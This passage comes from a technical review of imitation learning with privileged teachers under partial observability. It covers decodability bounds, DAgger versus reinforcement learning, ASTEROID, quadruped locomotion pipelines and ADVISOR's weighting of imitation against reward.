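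With a large enough network and plenty of data, the remaining cross-entropy has two parts. The first is the expert's randomness, which is harmless because the learner can reproduce it. For example, an expert that picks between two equally good footholds at random leaves a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats. The engineer can calculate this part from the expert's action probabilities and subtract it. The second part is the average divergence from the expert that no learner with these observations can avoid. For a robot whose actions are joint positions, the equivalent is the variance of the expert's command among situations that look alike to the learner.

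Training examples should come from situations that a learner would reach. In recordings of the Lighthouse expert with 10 steps to each end, only the first step is unpredictable to a network that remembers its last move, so the network's average error is 0.69 / 10, or about 0.07. On the path of a learner that is still searching, the error is 0.69 at every step. If a rough first learner collects such situations, a teacher can label them, but recordings from a human demonstrator don't include them.

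How much an error matters also depends on how bad a wrong action would be, as the example of the robot crossing the road shows. It helps to list the situations with the largest remaining error and judge how bad a wrong action would be in each. ADVISOR makes a similar comparison during training, using an auxiliary actor that only imitates.

### Estimating the ceiling with nearest neighbours

In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) estimate directly, without training a predictor, how often any learner could agree with its teacher. They study how to decide which measurements to take before classifying a case, such as which tests to order for a patient. The teacher sees the correct diagnosis and the results of tests not yet ordered. It ranks each available test by how far the classifier's predicted probabilities would be from the truth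 after adding that result. The learner must choose using only the results it already has.

Many different teacher choices may go with the same visible results. A learner that always gives one answer does best to give the teacher's most common choice, so its highest possible rate of agreement is

average over visible results x of: max_a P( teacher chooses a | x )

Meng's team defines recoverability as the largest share of the teacher's choices that a learner can reproduce. For each case, the team finds the cases with the most similar visible results and calculates the share in which the teacher made the most common choice. If the teacher chose a blood test in 5 of 10 similar cases, a scan in 3 and a biopsy in 2, the case counts as 0.5. The estimate of recoverability is the average over all cases.

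The table shows the estimates when the learner has only the free information, such as a patient's age and sex. It also shows the classifier's accuracy at a fixed middle budget when the teacher or the learner chose what to buy.

| Dataset | Paid options | Estimated ceiling on agreement | Accuracy, teacher choosing | Accuracy, learner choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (synthetic) | 11 | 30% | 99% | 68% |
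| Adult (census) | 12 | 39% | 97% | 81% |
| Heart disease | 11 | 42% | 85% | 64% |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 11 | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| PhysioNet (intensive care) | 9 | 44% | 93% | 72% |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 6 | 51% | 95% | 82% |

By these estimates, even the best possible learner would disagree with the teacher on about half of its first choices or more. This ceiling on agreement is only a rough guide to the loss in accuracy, since a learner that disagrees with the teacher may have picked a test that is nearly as useful. Cube has the lowest ceiling and the largest loss, but PhysioNet loses about twice as much accuracy as MiniBooNE despite having a slightly higher ceiling.

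The method depends on neighbouring cases being alike. To check this, Meng and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs of cases and tested whether closer pairs more often had the same correct label. They also compared the mix of labels among a case's 10 nearest neighbours with the trained classifier's probabilities. Results on both checks generally improved as the learner acquired more information. When the learner had only the information it started with, the correlation between the neighbours' labels and the classifier's output was 0.94 for MiniBooNE and 0.81 for glioma, but 0.54 for PhysioNet and 0.10 for Cube. The estimates in the table come from this early stage, so those for PhysioNet and Cube are the least reliable. Both checks also compare only labels, so they don't test whether the teacher makes similar choices for neighbouring cases, which is what the ceiling concerns.

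Small groups of neighbours also push the estimate up. With 11 options and 10 neighbours, the most common choice of a teacher that chose at random would still account for about 26% of the neighbours. If the groups are that small, the 9% random-guess rate that Meng's team gives for comparison is too low a baseline, and Cube's 30% may be little better than chance. Poorly matched neighbours push the estimate down, because they mix cases that the learner could have told apart. An engineer who uses the method should repeat it with several group sizes and with the teacher's choices shuffled.

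### Missing information, too little data or too small a network

An error that remains in either test may have a cause other than missing information. The most useful comparison is between the error on training examples and on new ones.

A network trained on too few examples fits them but does much worse on new ones, and more data reduces the error on new examples. A network that is too small has similarly high errors on training and new examples, and enlarging it reduces both. Missing information also leaves both errors high and close together once there is enough data, but enlarging the network then reduces only the training error, because the network memorises the training examples. So the engineer can add data until the two errors meet, enlarge the network, and repeat until the error at which they meet stops falling.

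That level applies only to the input the network received, so the engineer should try giving the network a longer history before concluding that the sensors are inadequate. If the error falls, as it would for the ball after a second photograph, the missing information was in the past observations and the learner needs more memory.

Another check is to add the privileged information to the network's input. If the error stays high, missing information is not the main cause. If the error falls, the observations may lack the information, or they may contain it in a form that the network failed to extract, such as a distant obstacle only a few pixels wide. More images and a larger network can help only in the second case. Mammadov's group used this check in the experiments described in the previous section.

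In controls of this kind, Meng's team found that replacing the learner's network with a wider one, a transformer or a cross-attention model changed accuracy by an average of at most about one percentage point, so the size and type of network were probably not the main limit. Training a learner on the same cases used to test it closed between 16% (MiniBooNE) and 54% (glioma) of the accuracy gap to the teacher. The team concludes that most of the remaining gap comes from missing information.

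The second control is weaker evidence than it seems. A learner trained on its own test cases can memorise the teacher's choices, so it may beat the true ceiling. If it still falls well short of the teacher, this may be because training did not fit the cases closely. The paper's appendix attributes a low share to the network or the classifier, and a high share to a shortage of data or regularisation. Training on more and more patients and checking whether accuracy on new patients levels off would separate these explanations better.

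## Choosing between imitating the expert and learning from reward alone

Most walking robots rarely have to search for anything, so the tiger problem is a poor model of them. But their cameras don't quite reveal the state either, because a single image doesn't show how fast an ankle is turning, and one leg may hide the other. Song, Rohatgi, Singh and Bagnell study this intermediate case in *To Distill or Decide*. They compare distillation from a teacher that sees the state with reinforcement learning that uses no privileged information, not even in the critic.

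They first tested how far camera images fall short of the deterministic filter condition, under which the history always reveals the state. They trained networks to predict the simulator's state from the last one to five images, using 2,000 episodes of an expert walking and running. The error was largest in the first few steps and never vanished. For the humanoid, the networks predicted the left ankle's angular velocity worst, with an error of 0.82 on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1. The error for the left elbow's angle was 0.006. The team acknowledges that some of this error could also come from too little data or too small a network.

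### How uncertain the learner is, and how much it needs to remember

The decodability error measures how uncertain the learner remains when it uses its whole history:

decodability error = average of ( 1 − max_s b(s) )

Here b is the learner's belief, and the average is over the histories its own policy produces. In the tiger problem, 1 − max b is 0.5 before the first growl, 0.15 after one growl and 0.03 after two that agree. The imitator never listens, so its decodability error stays at 0.5.

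This quantity limits what distillation can lose. A perfect imitator acts as if it drew a state at random from its belief and then did what the expert would do there. If its largest belief is m, it draws the wrong state with probability

1 − Σ_s b(s)² ≤ 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m)

which is at most twice the decodability error. After one growl, the probability is 1 − 0.85² − 0.15² = 0.255, and the limit is 0.30. If the total reward of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the imitator therefore earns at most 2 × (the sum of the decodability errors over all steps) less than the expert. The tiger problem agrees with this. Copying the expert after one growl earns 28.05 less than the expert gets for opening a door, and 28.05 is 0.255 of the 110 points between the best and worst outcomes.

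Engineers usually give the learner only its last few observations, called a frame stack, instead of the full history. The belief contraction error for a stack of L frames is the average summed absolute difference between the belief calculated from the full history and the belief calculated from the last L steps alone, starting from complete ignorance. Suppose a listener in the tiger problem remembers only the latest growl. After two growls, its belief is always 85% to 15%, but the full history would give 97% to 3% if the growls agreed and 50% to 50% if they conflicted. The error averages 0.36.

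When this error is small, a reinforcement learner can treat the frame stack almost as if it were the state. The belief can still be spread over several states, because the learner can find out from the rewards which action is best when it is unsure. An imitator copies the expert's mixture of actions instead. Even with a small error, ordinary reinforcement learning has no formal guarantee, since small errors can build up. The guarantee Song's team uses also needs fairly informative observations and a specialised algorithm.

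### Observations that are occasionally wrong

In a Block MDP, two different states never produce the same observation. Song and his co-authors relax this rule in their perturbed Block MDP, where an observation follows it with probability 1 − δ and with probability δ can be anything, including an image that looks exactly like another state. If glare spoils one camera frame in 100, δ is 0.01. The learner isn't told which frames are spoiled.

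With S states, the team proves that the belief contraction error is at most

2 √S (8δ)^(L/2)

so for δ below 1/8, each extra frame multiplies the bound by √(8δ), or about 0.28 when δ = 0.01. This holds however the state changes from step to step. Reinforcement learning can thus compensate for bad frames with a longer stack, although the computing time in the guarantee grows exponentially with L.

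For distillation, the way the state changes matters. Suppose each action has exactly one result, so that the only randomness is in the starting state and the observations. Each new frame then tends to narrow the belief, and nothing widens it again. The decodability error shrinks exponentially as the episode goes on, and its sum over all steps stays on the order of δ, no matter how long the episode is. Adding the loss from limited memory gives

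expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ c δ + 2 H √S (8δ)^(L/2)

for some constant c, where H is the number of steps. The first term is the loss from the opening steps, when the learner hasn't seen enough yet. The second comes from forgetting, and a longer stack reduces it. With 100 states, 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.07 for a stack of ten frames, but above 1 for seven or fewer, which guarantees nothing. The experiments below mostly use three frames, so the theorem is better read as describing a pattern than as predicting a score.

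If the state also changes at random, more memory may not help. For example, a lamp might turn red or green at random every second, with a sensor that misreads it once in 100 times. The expert sees the lamp and presses the matching button. Old readings give no information about the present colour, so the belief contraction error is zero even with one frame, but the decodability error stays at 0.01 however many frames the learner remembers. The imitator follows the sensor 99% of the time, so it presses the correct button with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802 and makes about two mistakes in 100 steps.

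Song's team uses an extreme case like this one to prove that a learner's behaviour can differ from the expert's by an amount that grows with δ × H until it reaches its maximum, however long the stack is. The theorem compares the learner with the expert, so this difference includes the unavoidable shortfall. In the lamp example, a reinforcement learner would always follow the sensor and make one mistake in 100 steps, so half of the imitator's mistakes are imitation gap and the other half are unavoidable.

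### Experiments on three simulated bodies

The team tested these ideas on three tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies: dog-walk, humanoid-walk and walker-run, in which a flat two-legged figure has to run. The teachers learned from the simulator's exact state with MrQ, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm. The learners received the last three images and copied the teacher by behaviour cloning or DAgger. For comparison, other learners received the same images but learned from reward with MrQ. The team ran every experiment five times.

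Without motor noise, DAgger achieved the highest return on all three tasks. It also needed less computing time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time spent training the teacher. Behaviour cloning was competitive on walker-run but not on the dog or the humanoid.

The team also varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps. Behaviour cloning lost a larger share of the possible reward as episodes got longer, and so did DAgger, though the effect was weaker. Other researchers had found little such effect on similar tasks in which the learner had all the information it needed. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that missing information, more than a shortage of data, makes the errors accumulate.

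They then made the dynamics random by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to every action, and tried stacks of two, three and four frames. Reinforcement learning now outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Longer stacks took more computing time and sometimes improved reinforcement learning, but did not help DAgger. The effects of noise and stack length both fit the theory.

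A direct attempt to measure belief contraction fitted the explanation less well. The team trained networks to predict a probability distribution over states from two to five frames and compared them with a network that saw ten frames. The difference shrank only modestly with each added frame, and motor noise barely changed it. Dog-walk had the largest difference, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible return on that task. The experiments support the rule that noise favours reinforcement learning, but they don't establish that belief contraction is the reason.

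### Why a noisier expert can be easier to copy

*To Distill or Decide* found that a robot can learn better from a teacher trained with more motor noise than the robot itself has. The team trained teachers at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and used DAgger to distill each one into a learner that had to walk at 0.2. Some of the teachers trained above 0.2 produced better learners than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a substantial margin on humanoid-walk and a modest one on dog-walk.

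The explanation starts from a weakness of the decodability error, which counts uncertainty about the state even when it makes no difference to the expert's action. Take again the teacher that grips light and heavy cups alike. If both weights are equally likely, the decodability error is 0.5, but the learner loses nothing. The team therefore defines an action-prediction error:

action-prediction error = average of ( 1 − max_a m(a) )

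where m(a) is the expert's average probability of action a, given the learner's belief. For the cups this is zero. The earlier limit on the loss still holds with this quantity in place of the decodability error. A learner can thus benefit from a teacher that acts alike in similar states, which the paper calls a smoother expert.

Motor noise can make a teacher easier to imitate. Suppose a robot arm has to grasp a handle 20 centimetres long, and any point on it will do. A teacher with perfect control has no reason to prefer one point, so it may aim for the left end when the handle is in one position and for the right end when the handle is a centimetre further along. A learner that can't judge the position to the centimetre can't predict these commands, and if it aims for an end it may miss. A teacher whose hand shakes by several centimetres has to aim near the middle every time, so its command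 changes only slightly when the handle moves a centimetre.

With too much motor noise, no aim is reliable, and the teacher may do something quite different or simply do worse. Song and his co-authors stress that their version of this argument does not guarantee improvement in general, because it depends on the teacher choosing consistently among the safe actions. They also measured the effect, using the squared error in predicting the teacher's commands as a stand-in. The teacher trained at 0.2 was harder to predict than some trained with more noise, and the more predictable teachers generally produced better learners. When the learner's own task had no motor noise, the benefit disappeared, and the teacher trained without noise was the best to copy.

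The teacher has to train with the noise. Adding noise only after training would also smooth the teacher's action distribution, but its early actions would then prepare for later ones that it no longer takes precisely.

Two studies of robot hands and arms support the same conclusion, although they changed what the teacher sees rather than how steadily it moves. *End-to-end RL Improves Dexterous Grasping Policies* (2025) trained teachers for a multi-fingered hand on depth images and distilled them into learners with ordinary colour cameras. These learners grasped better, both in simulation and on a real robot, than learners distilled from teachers that received the exact state. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a teacher for inserting a peg sees a cloud of points on the objects' surfaces instead of the objects' exact poses, so it cannot distinguish orientations that would look the same to the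 learner's camera. Learners copied from such a teacher, trained with rewards and starting positions that respect the same symmetry, succeeded in 98–99% of simulated attempts.

### Results on other tasks

An earlier comparison, *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024), covered more tasks. It used two methods to train policies on 16 simulated tasks, three times each. One method used DAgger to distill a teacher that saw the state into a learner that saw images. The other was reinforcement learning from images. Its critic saw the state, although *To Distill or Decide* describes the method as reinforcement learning without privileged information. Mu's team chose this method so that both would have the extra information.

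The table gives selected average results. The first five rows are success rates, and the last three are scores out of 1,000.

| Task | Distillation with DAgger | Reinforcement learning from images |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 98% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 96% | 44% |
| Insert a peg | 71% | 0% |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 84% | 10% |
| Move a ball with the hand | 49% | 0% |
| Swimmer with six links | 509 | 594 |
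| Walker-run | 771 | 812 |
| Humanoid-walk | 296 | 92 |

By the reported 95% confidence intervals, distillation was clearly better on eight of the 16 tasks, reinforcement learning was clearly better on three, and the other five showed no clear difference. Distillation's advantage was mainly on the tasks Mu and colleagues call hard, where reinforcement learning needs more than 4 million steps to converge even with access to the state. Distillation also usually took less computing time.

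Reinforcement learning never inserted a peg, and Mu's team suspects this is because the noisy signals from trial and error make it hard to train an image-processing network. If so, it failed because learning to process images was difficult, not because the learner lacked information.

The two studies share two tasks. Both found distillation ahead of reinforcement learning on humanoid-walk. On walker-run, Mu's team found reinforcement learning slightly ahead, while Song's team found DAgger ahead. The teams used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a gap of 41 points in 1,000 is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

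Faster methods have since weakened the case for distillation. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) presents a method that learns from images in about the time it takes to train a teacher and distill it. On its simulated robots, the distilled policies stopped improving too early and failed in certain states, while the new method's policies kept running. The paper concludes that distillation can match reinforcement learning on moderately difficult tasks but falls further behind on harder ones, the opposite of what Mu and colleagues found. The new method's developers ran the comparison themselves, but the disagreement suggests that it matters why a task is hard. Some tasks are hard because the solution is difficult to discover, as with a peg that reinforcement learning never learns to insert, while others are hard because the teacher relies on details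 that the camera misses, and there imitation does badly.

*One Phase Is Enough* (2026), which compares the two approaches on contact-rich manipulation, notes that engineers can now give a reinforcement learner an image-processing network already trained on other images and keep it fixed, so the learner no longer has to get its visual features from the reward.

There is less evidence about poor sensors than about unsteady motors. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars on a motorway, either alone or with a weak pull towards a teacher that saw every vehicle. When each other vehicle was hidden 10% of the time, the average returns were 137 alone and 138 with the teacher. When each was hidden half the time, they were 75 and 96, from three runs whose results varied widely. But the learner without a teacher saw only the current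 moment, while the guided one saw the last three. This extra memory alone could explain the difference, because the simulator chose the hidden vehicles afresh at every step, so a vehicle hidden half the time was missing from all three moments only one time in eight.

### Which to try first

If a simulator can supply the state, distillation with DAgger is the sensible first method to try for a robot whose cameras show nearly everything and whose motors follow commands accurately. The teacher's score also provides a benchmark for the learner. Distillation is also the better choice when reinforcement learning from images makes no progress, as with the peg.

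If the learner falls well short of its teacher and the motors or surroundings are unpredictable, a good next step is to retrain the teacher with more motor noise, which takes little computing because the teacher still needs no images. An engineer can train several teachers at different noise levels and distil the ones whose actions a network predicts best from the learner's observations. If that isn't enough, reinforcement learning with a longer frame stack may do better, given enough computing time. It is also the natural starting point when the task is known to be learnable from images or when no simulator can supply the state.

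The evidence for the rule about noise comes from three simulated bodies and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. The experiments added artificial noise independently at each step, whereas a worn joint or a slippery floor causes the same error for minutes at a time. The theorems also assume that bad observations occur independently, so they don't cover a lorry that hides a pedestrian for several seconds. Song and colleagues also left out tasks where the learner must deliberately gather information. On those, as in the Corners task described earlier, reinforcement learning should come first.

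## Labelling the learner's own path with expert actions

DAgger outscored behaviour cloning on all three of Song's simulated bodies, although both methods learned to copy the same teacher from images. Unlike behaviour cloning, DAgger also trains on the situations the learner gets into.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round the teacher usually acts alone, and the first learner trains on the recorded situations and the teacher's actions. In later rounds the learner controls some or all of the steps, and the teacher labels every situation with the action it would have taken. The next learner then trains on all the examples collected so far. At the end the engineer keeps the learner that does best in a test.

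If the teacher sees more than the learner, the label comes from the true state but the training input contains only the learner's history.

### Handing control to the learner

In round i the teacher controls each step with probability β_i, which falls from round to round. Ross and his co-authors tried multiplying β by a fixed factor each round, and also letting the teacher act only in the first round. Their guarantee requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero. Over 20 rounds, the teacher controls 10% of all steps with a factor of 0.5 and 44% with a factor of 0.9.

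Reducing β matters more when the teacher has extra information, because its moves reveal some of that information in the history. Suppose the teacher controls half the steps in the Lighthouse corridor, and the learner picks a direction at random for the rest. A step to the right then happens 75% of the time if the goal is on the right and 25% if it is on the left. A learner trained on these histories will treat a step to the right as evidence that the goal is on the right, even when it is acting without the teacher and chose that step at random.

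### Recovering from mistakes

A cloned learner that makes a mistake may reach a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make another. Ross's team compares the guarantees for a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the recorded situations, cloning can add up to T²ε to the total penalty. If ε is instead the fraction of situations on the learner's own path where they disagree, the added penalty is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 5, the limits are 100 and 0.5.

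One of the 2010 experiments already had a better-informed teacher, a planning program for Super Mario Bros. that read the game's internal state and calculated the exact consequences of future actions. The learner received features of the last four images and of its own recent actions. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get away from one. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, and more recordings did not help. DAgger's early rounds included those situations, and its learners covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

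But if states that call for different actions look alike to the learner, ε cannot fall below some positive value, and u may be large. In the tiger problem, ε is 0.5 and opening the wrong door scores 110 points less than opening the right one. DAgger changes the weights used to average the teacher's actions so that they reflect the situations the learner meets when it acts. The teacher never listens, so no choice of weights can make the learner listen.

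### How a cloned learner locks on to its first guess

Changing the weights does fix another problem. Driving researchers had observed since 2006 that cloned policies tend to repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command, and that giving them a longer history can make this worse. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) traced this to the learner treating its own past actions as if they were the expert's.

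An illustration from earlier work can be pictured as a panel of five buttons. One button, chosen at random, is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which it is and usually presses it. Each press produces a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes mistaken. The learner can use these signals to find the correct button.

Suppose the expert presses the correct button 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is mistaken 30% of the time. The learner presses button 1 at random and the signal is "wrong". By Bayes' rule, the probability that button 1 is correct should fall from 20% to

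0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 10%

In the expert's recordings, however, a press of button 1 usually means that button 1 is correct. Among the recorded histories that begin with this press and this signal, the share in which button 1 is correct is

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

A learner that has cloned the recordings perfectly therefore presses button 1 again about 72% of the time. After a second "wrong", the 79% figure rises to 98%, because the cloned learner becomes surer of a button as it keeps pressing it.

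DAgger removes the factors 0.9 and 0.025. The learner chose its presses without knowing the correct button, so the presses in DAgger's data carry no information about it, leaving only the signals to predict it from.

Swamy and his co-authors simulated both kinds of learner for 2,000 steps, using exact probabilities and a range of error rates. The DAgger-style learner matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. The cloned learner matched it at some error rates and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. By the formulas above, if the expert is right 90% of the time, the boundary is at a signal error rate of about 2.7%. Above that rate, a clone that starts on a wrong button may never leave it. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the boundary rises to about 14%, because the clone learns to trust a single press less.

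### When the hidden information becomes clear in time

Swamy's team generalises this to tasks with a hidden context that stays the same throughout an episode. The team calls such a task asymptotically realizable if a long enough history reveals what the learner needs to know about the context and the learner's network can represent a policy whose mismatch with the expert shrinks to zero as the history grows.

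The theorem concerns the average reward per step in very long episodes. With DAgger, the learner's average falls short of the expert's by at most the mismatch that remains at the end, multiplied by a constant that reflects how much reward is lost in recovering from a mistake. If the mismatch shrinks to zero, so does the shortfall. For cloning, the bound on the shortfall adds up the mismatches at every step, including the early ones when the learner was guessing. On some problems, cloning provably loses that much.

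The theorem's conditions exclude the tiger problem. They require the history to reveal the context whatever policy the learner follows, but a learner that never listens doesn't find out which door hides the tiger. The theorem also concerns average performance over a long episode, which ignores early losses, so it gives little assurance where the first mistake is fatal.

The 2022 experiments used simulated running bodies. In one, the expert knew a target speed that changed from episode to episode, and the learner was told only whether it was running faster or slower than that. Giving a cloned learner the last five steps made it worse on average. The same history did not make DAgger worse, and with enough time its learner predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without. The results come from four runs of each method.

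### When labels on one path point to different goals

The buttons give a signal after every press, but in many searches the learner has to carry out a whole plan before it finds out anything. This can make DAgger worse than cloning. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*. The learner can follow the same path in episodes with different hidden goals, and at each step the teacher's label points to that episode's goal. The learner therefore wanders between goals, as the imitator in the Lighthouse does, while a cloned learner with memory picks one goal and goes all the way to it.

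In the Lighthouse corridor, where the learner starts ten steps from each end and can see one step away, the time limit determines whether cloning or DAgger does better. With a limit of 20 steps, the cloned learner finds the goal half the time and the DAgger learner about 4% of the time. With 400 steps, the DAgger learner almost always finds it, but the cloned learner still succeeds only about half the time because it never turns back.

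Poddar's team reports that DAgger did worse than plain cloning on its tasks. DAgger did better than cloning in Mammadov's Corners task, perhaps because the 60-step limit left enough time for some wandering to help. Neither result contradicts Swamy's theorem, which is about episodes that never end.

### Using the learner's attempts only as context

Poddar and colleagues' method, ASTEROID, uses the learner's path as input but takes no labels from it. For each training task, the learner first makes some attempts without knowing the goal. The teacher then does the same task from the start, with the same goal. The training example is the learner's attempts followed by the teacher's run, and the loss counts only the teacher's actions.

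Suppose one of three doors hides a reward, and the correct door stays the same over several episodes. The first learner has seen only the teacher's runs, so it picks a door at random and succeeds a third of the time. In the next round, it makes one attempt before each teacher run. When it tries door A and fails, the teacher goes to B or C, so the second learner picks one of those two and succeeds half the time. The second learner then makes two attempts before each teacher run. After failures at A and B, the teacher always goes to C, and so does the third learner. The teacher's runs show which doors are still possible, even though the teacher never searches.

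For a task that lasts a single episode, the learner acts until a random moment and the teacher finishes the episode. Over the rounds, the learner acts for longer before handing over. Because the teacher pursues one goal to the end, the learner also learns to stick to a plan.

A learner trained perfectly this way behaves as if it drew one possible world from its belief, acted for a whole episode as the teacher would act in that world, and then updated its belief. This is posterior sampling, an established exploration method. The paper proves that the limit on total error grows in proportion to the number of episodes if the learner trains on its own attempts, and with the square of that number if its training histories come from another policy. With an error of 1% and 40 episodes, the limits are 0.4 and 8.2. The proof requires that whoever produced the attempts did not know the hidden goal,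 for the same reason that the presses in Swamy's problem must carry no information.

On 11 sets of tasks, the paper reports that ASTEROID earned roughly twice the return of the alternatives for a fixed amount of exploration in use. In one task, where a simulated arm picked up a cube using only touch and its memory of its last actions, ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time and cloning about 48%. In another, where an arm with only a wrist camera had to find a peg and insert it, ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning from the same camera reached about 10% after more than four days. In a grid of 25 squares, however, reinforcement learning was competitive.

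The paper's figures for the peg task suggest about 25 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning, though it claims about a hundred times fewer. It lists about 16,000 training attempts, which come to 4 million steps if each lasts 240 steps, as in the tests, against 100 million for reinforcement learning. This excludes the teacher's own training, about eight hours of reinforcement learning. In a test on a real arm, with its cameras off and a cube somewhere in a strip of 10 by 2 centimetres, the method showed a gain of 40% over cloning, but each method had only ten trials.

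ASTEROID works if acting on a guess reveals whether the guess was right. Poddar's team acknowledges that the learner cannot reduce its uncertainty when doing so requires actions the teacher never takes. In the tiger problem it would still open a door at once, and in Warrington's grid it would never press the button that revealed the hazard. One way around this limit is to change the teacher, as the later section on A2D explains. The team also warns that the exploration may be unsafe and that posterior sampling is not the best way to explore.

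### The two-stage pipeline for walking robots

Walking avoids most of these difficulties because a robot gathers information about the ground with every step. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used this in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk through mud, snow and running water without cameras.

In the first stage, a teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. Besides the robot's own posture and motion, it received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and outside pushes. A small network compressed this privileged information into a short list of numbers, which the rest of the policy used to choose the foot movements.

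In the second stage, a learner received only a history of readings from the robot's body, such as its joint positions and orientation. According to *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), a review, this history covered two seconds, or 100 readings. The learner walked in the simulator while the teacher labelled each situation, as in DAgger with the learner always in control. Its loss had two parts:

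loss = (teacher's action − learner's action)² + (teacher's summary − learner's summary)²

The second part trains the learner to infer, from what it sensed during recent steps, the information about the ground that the teacher was given. Lee's team reports that reinforcement learning without a teacher did not succeed in a reasonable time because the reward signal was too sparse.

Memory let the robot respond when a front foot hit a step 16.8 centimetres high. It detected that the foot was trapped and lifted it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 centimetres for the left front foot instead of the usual 12.9. Nobody had programmed this reflex. A teacher that knows the height of the ground has little reason to hit the step, so its own recordings would presumably contain few trapped feet. Labelling the learner's path with the teacher's actions adds these cases to the training data.

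The robot also has time to use what it feels. It can recover easily from most stumbles, and DAgger's guarantee is strong when mistakes are easy to recover from. Friction or a heavy load also often stays the same for many steps, like the context in Swamy's theorem. In the Urban Circuit, a stage of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge for underground robots, the controller drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. But Lee and colleagues note that a blind robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to, and that its gait is fairly conservative because it has to feel its way. The cliff presents the same difficulty as the tiger problem, because the robot's first evidence of the danger comes too late.

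Rapid Motor Adaptation, the 2021 method described in the first section, keeps its original walking policy frozen in the second stage and passes it an estimate of the physical conditions. Poddar's team, which used the method as a comparison, argues that the frozen policy never received uncertain estimates in training, so the system never learns to explore. This matters less on a walking robot, where the estimate usually becomes good within a few steps.

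### Keeping or dropping the second stage

In 2026 many teams still train a teacher first, mostly because it saves time. Poddar's team reports that, on its peg task, a teacher given the exact positions of the peg and hole succeeded more than 90% of the time after about eight hours of training, while reinforcement learning from the wrist camera reached 10% after more than four days.

The case for dropping the second stage rests on learning from images now taking less computation, thanks to the faster policy-gradient method and the ready-made image networks described in the previous section. But neither shortens a search in which the reward arrives only after the robot has found something. Sun's group kept the teacher for its humanoid but also trained the learner on the task reward at the same time, which raises the question of how much weight each signal should get.

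## Weighting imitation against reward during training

A robot can learn to step over a stone it can see by imitating a teacher that sees more than it does, but it can't learn to look for stones this way. It can learn both skills from reward, but slowly, so engineers often combine imitation and reward.

### Imitation first, or a fixed sum

The simplest combination is to train by imitation for a while and then switch to reinforcement learning. Weihs and colleagues note that this has worked for the game of Go, robot motor skills and navigation. The method depends on imitation giving reinforcement learning a useful starting point, which it does not do in Poisoned Doors.

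Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning can also hurt performance. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) tested this sequence on simulated robots that had to gather information. Performance fell suddenly when reinforcement learning began, and the results were poor on every task. Once imitation stops, nothing keeps the learner close to the behavior it copied. The critic may also contribute, since it has had little practice estimating future reward when reinforcement learning begins.

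The other simple combination uses both losses throughout, in fixed proportions:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + c × imitation loss

Sun's humanoid and Haklidir's simulated cars, both from 2026, learned from sums of this general kind. The choice of c can decide whether the learner succeeds, as a calculation for Poisoned Doors shows. Let y be the probability that the learner opens one of the three unlocked doors, which earn −0.67 on average. A learner that doesn't know the code earns 0 at the locked door, so its expected reward is −0.67y. The imitation loss for the choice of door is log 3 − log y, which grows without limit as y approaches zero. The sum is smallest at

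y = 1.5 c, or y = 1 if 1.5 c is more than 1

With c = 1, the learner never chooses the locked door, so it cannot learn the code. With c = 0.1, it chooses the locked door 85% of the time. If it then learns the code, the locked door earns 1, the best y falls to 0.06 and the learner averages 0.9. The imitation loss permanently keeps the average 0.1 below 1 because it penalises the learner for becoming certain that the teacher's door is wrong. A good value of c also depends on the units of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, c = 1 would behave as c = 0.1 does here.

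### ADVISOR: a separate weight for each situation

ADVISOR, which Weihs's team proposed, imitates the teacher where the learner has enough information to copy it and relies on reward elsewhere. To tell the two cases apart, it trains a second policy, the auxiliary actor, by imitation alone. The two policies usually share one network and differ only in the last layer. The auxiliary actor's probabilities come to match the teacher's except where the teacher's choice depends on something hidden from the learner. There it can learn only the average of the teacher's actions, so its probabilities stay far from the teacher's.

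The weight on imitation in a given situation is

w = exp( −α × KL( teacher ‖ auxiliary actor ) )

and the main policy trains on

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss

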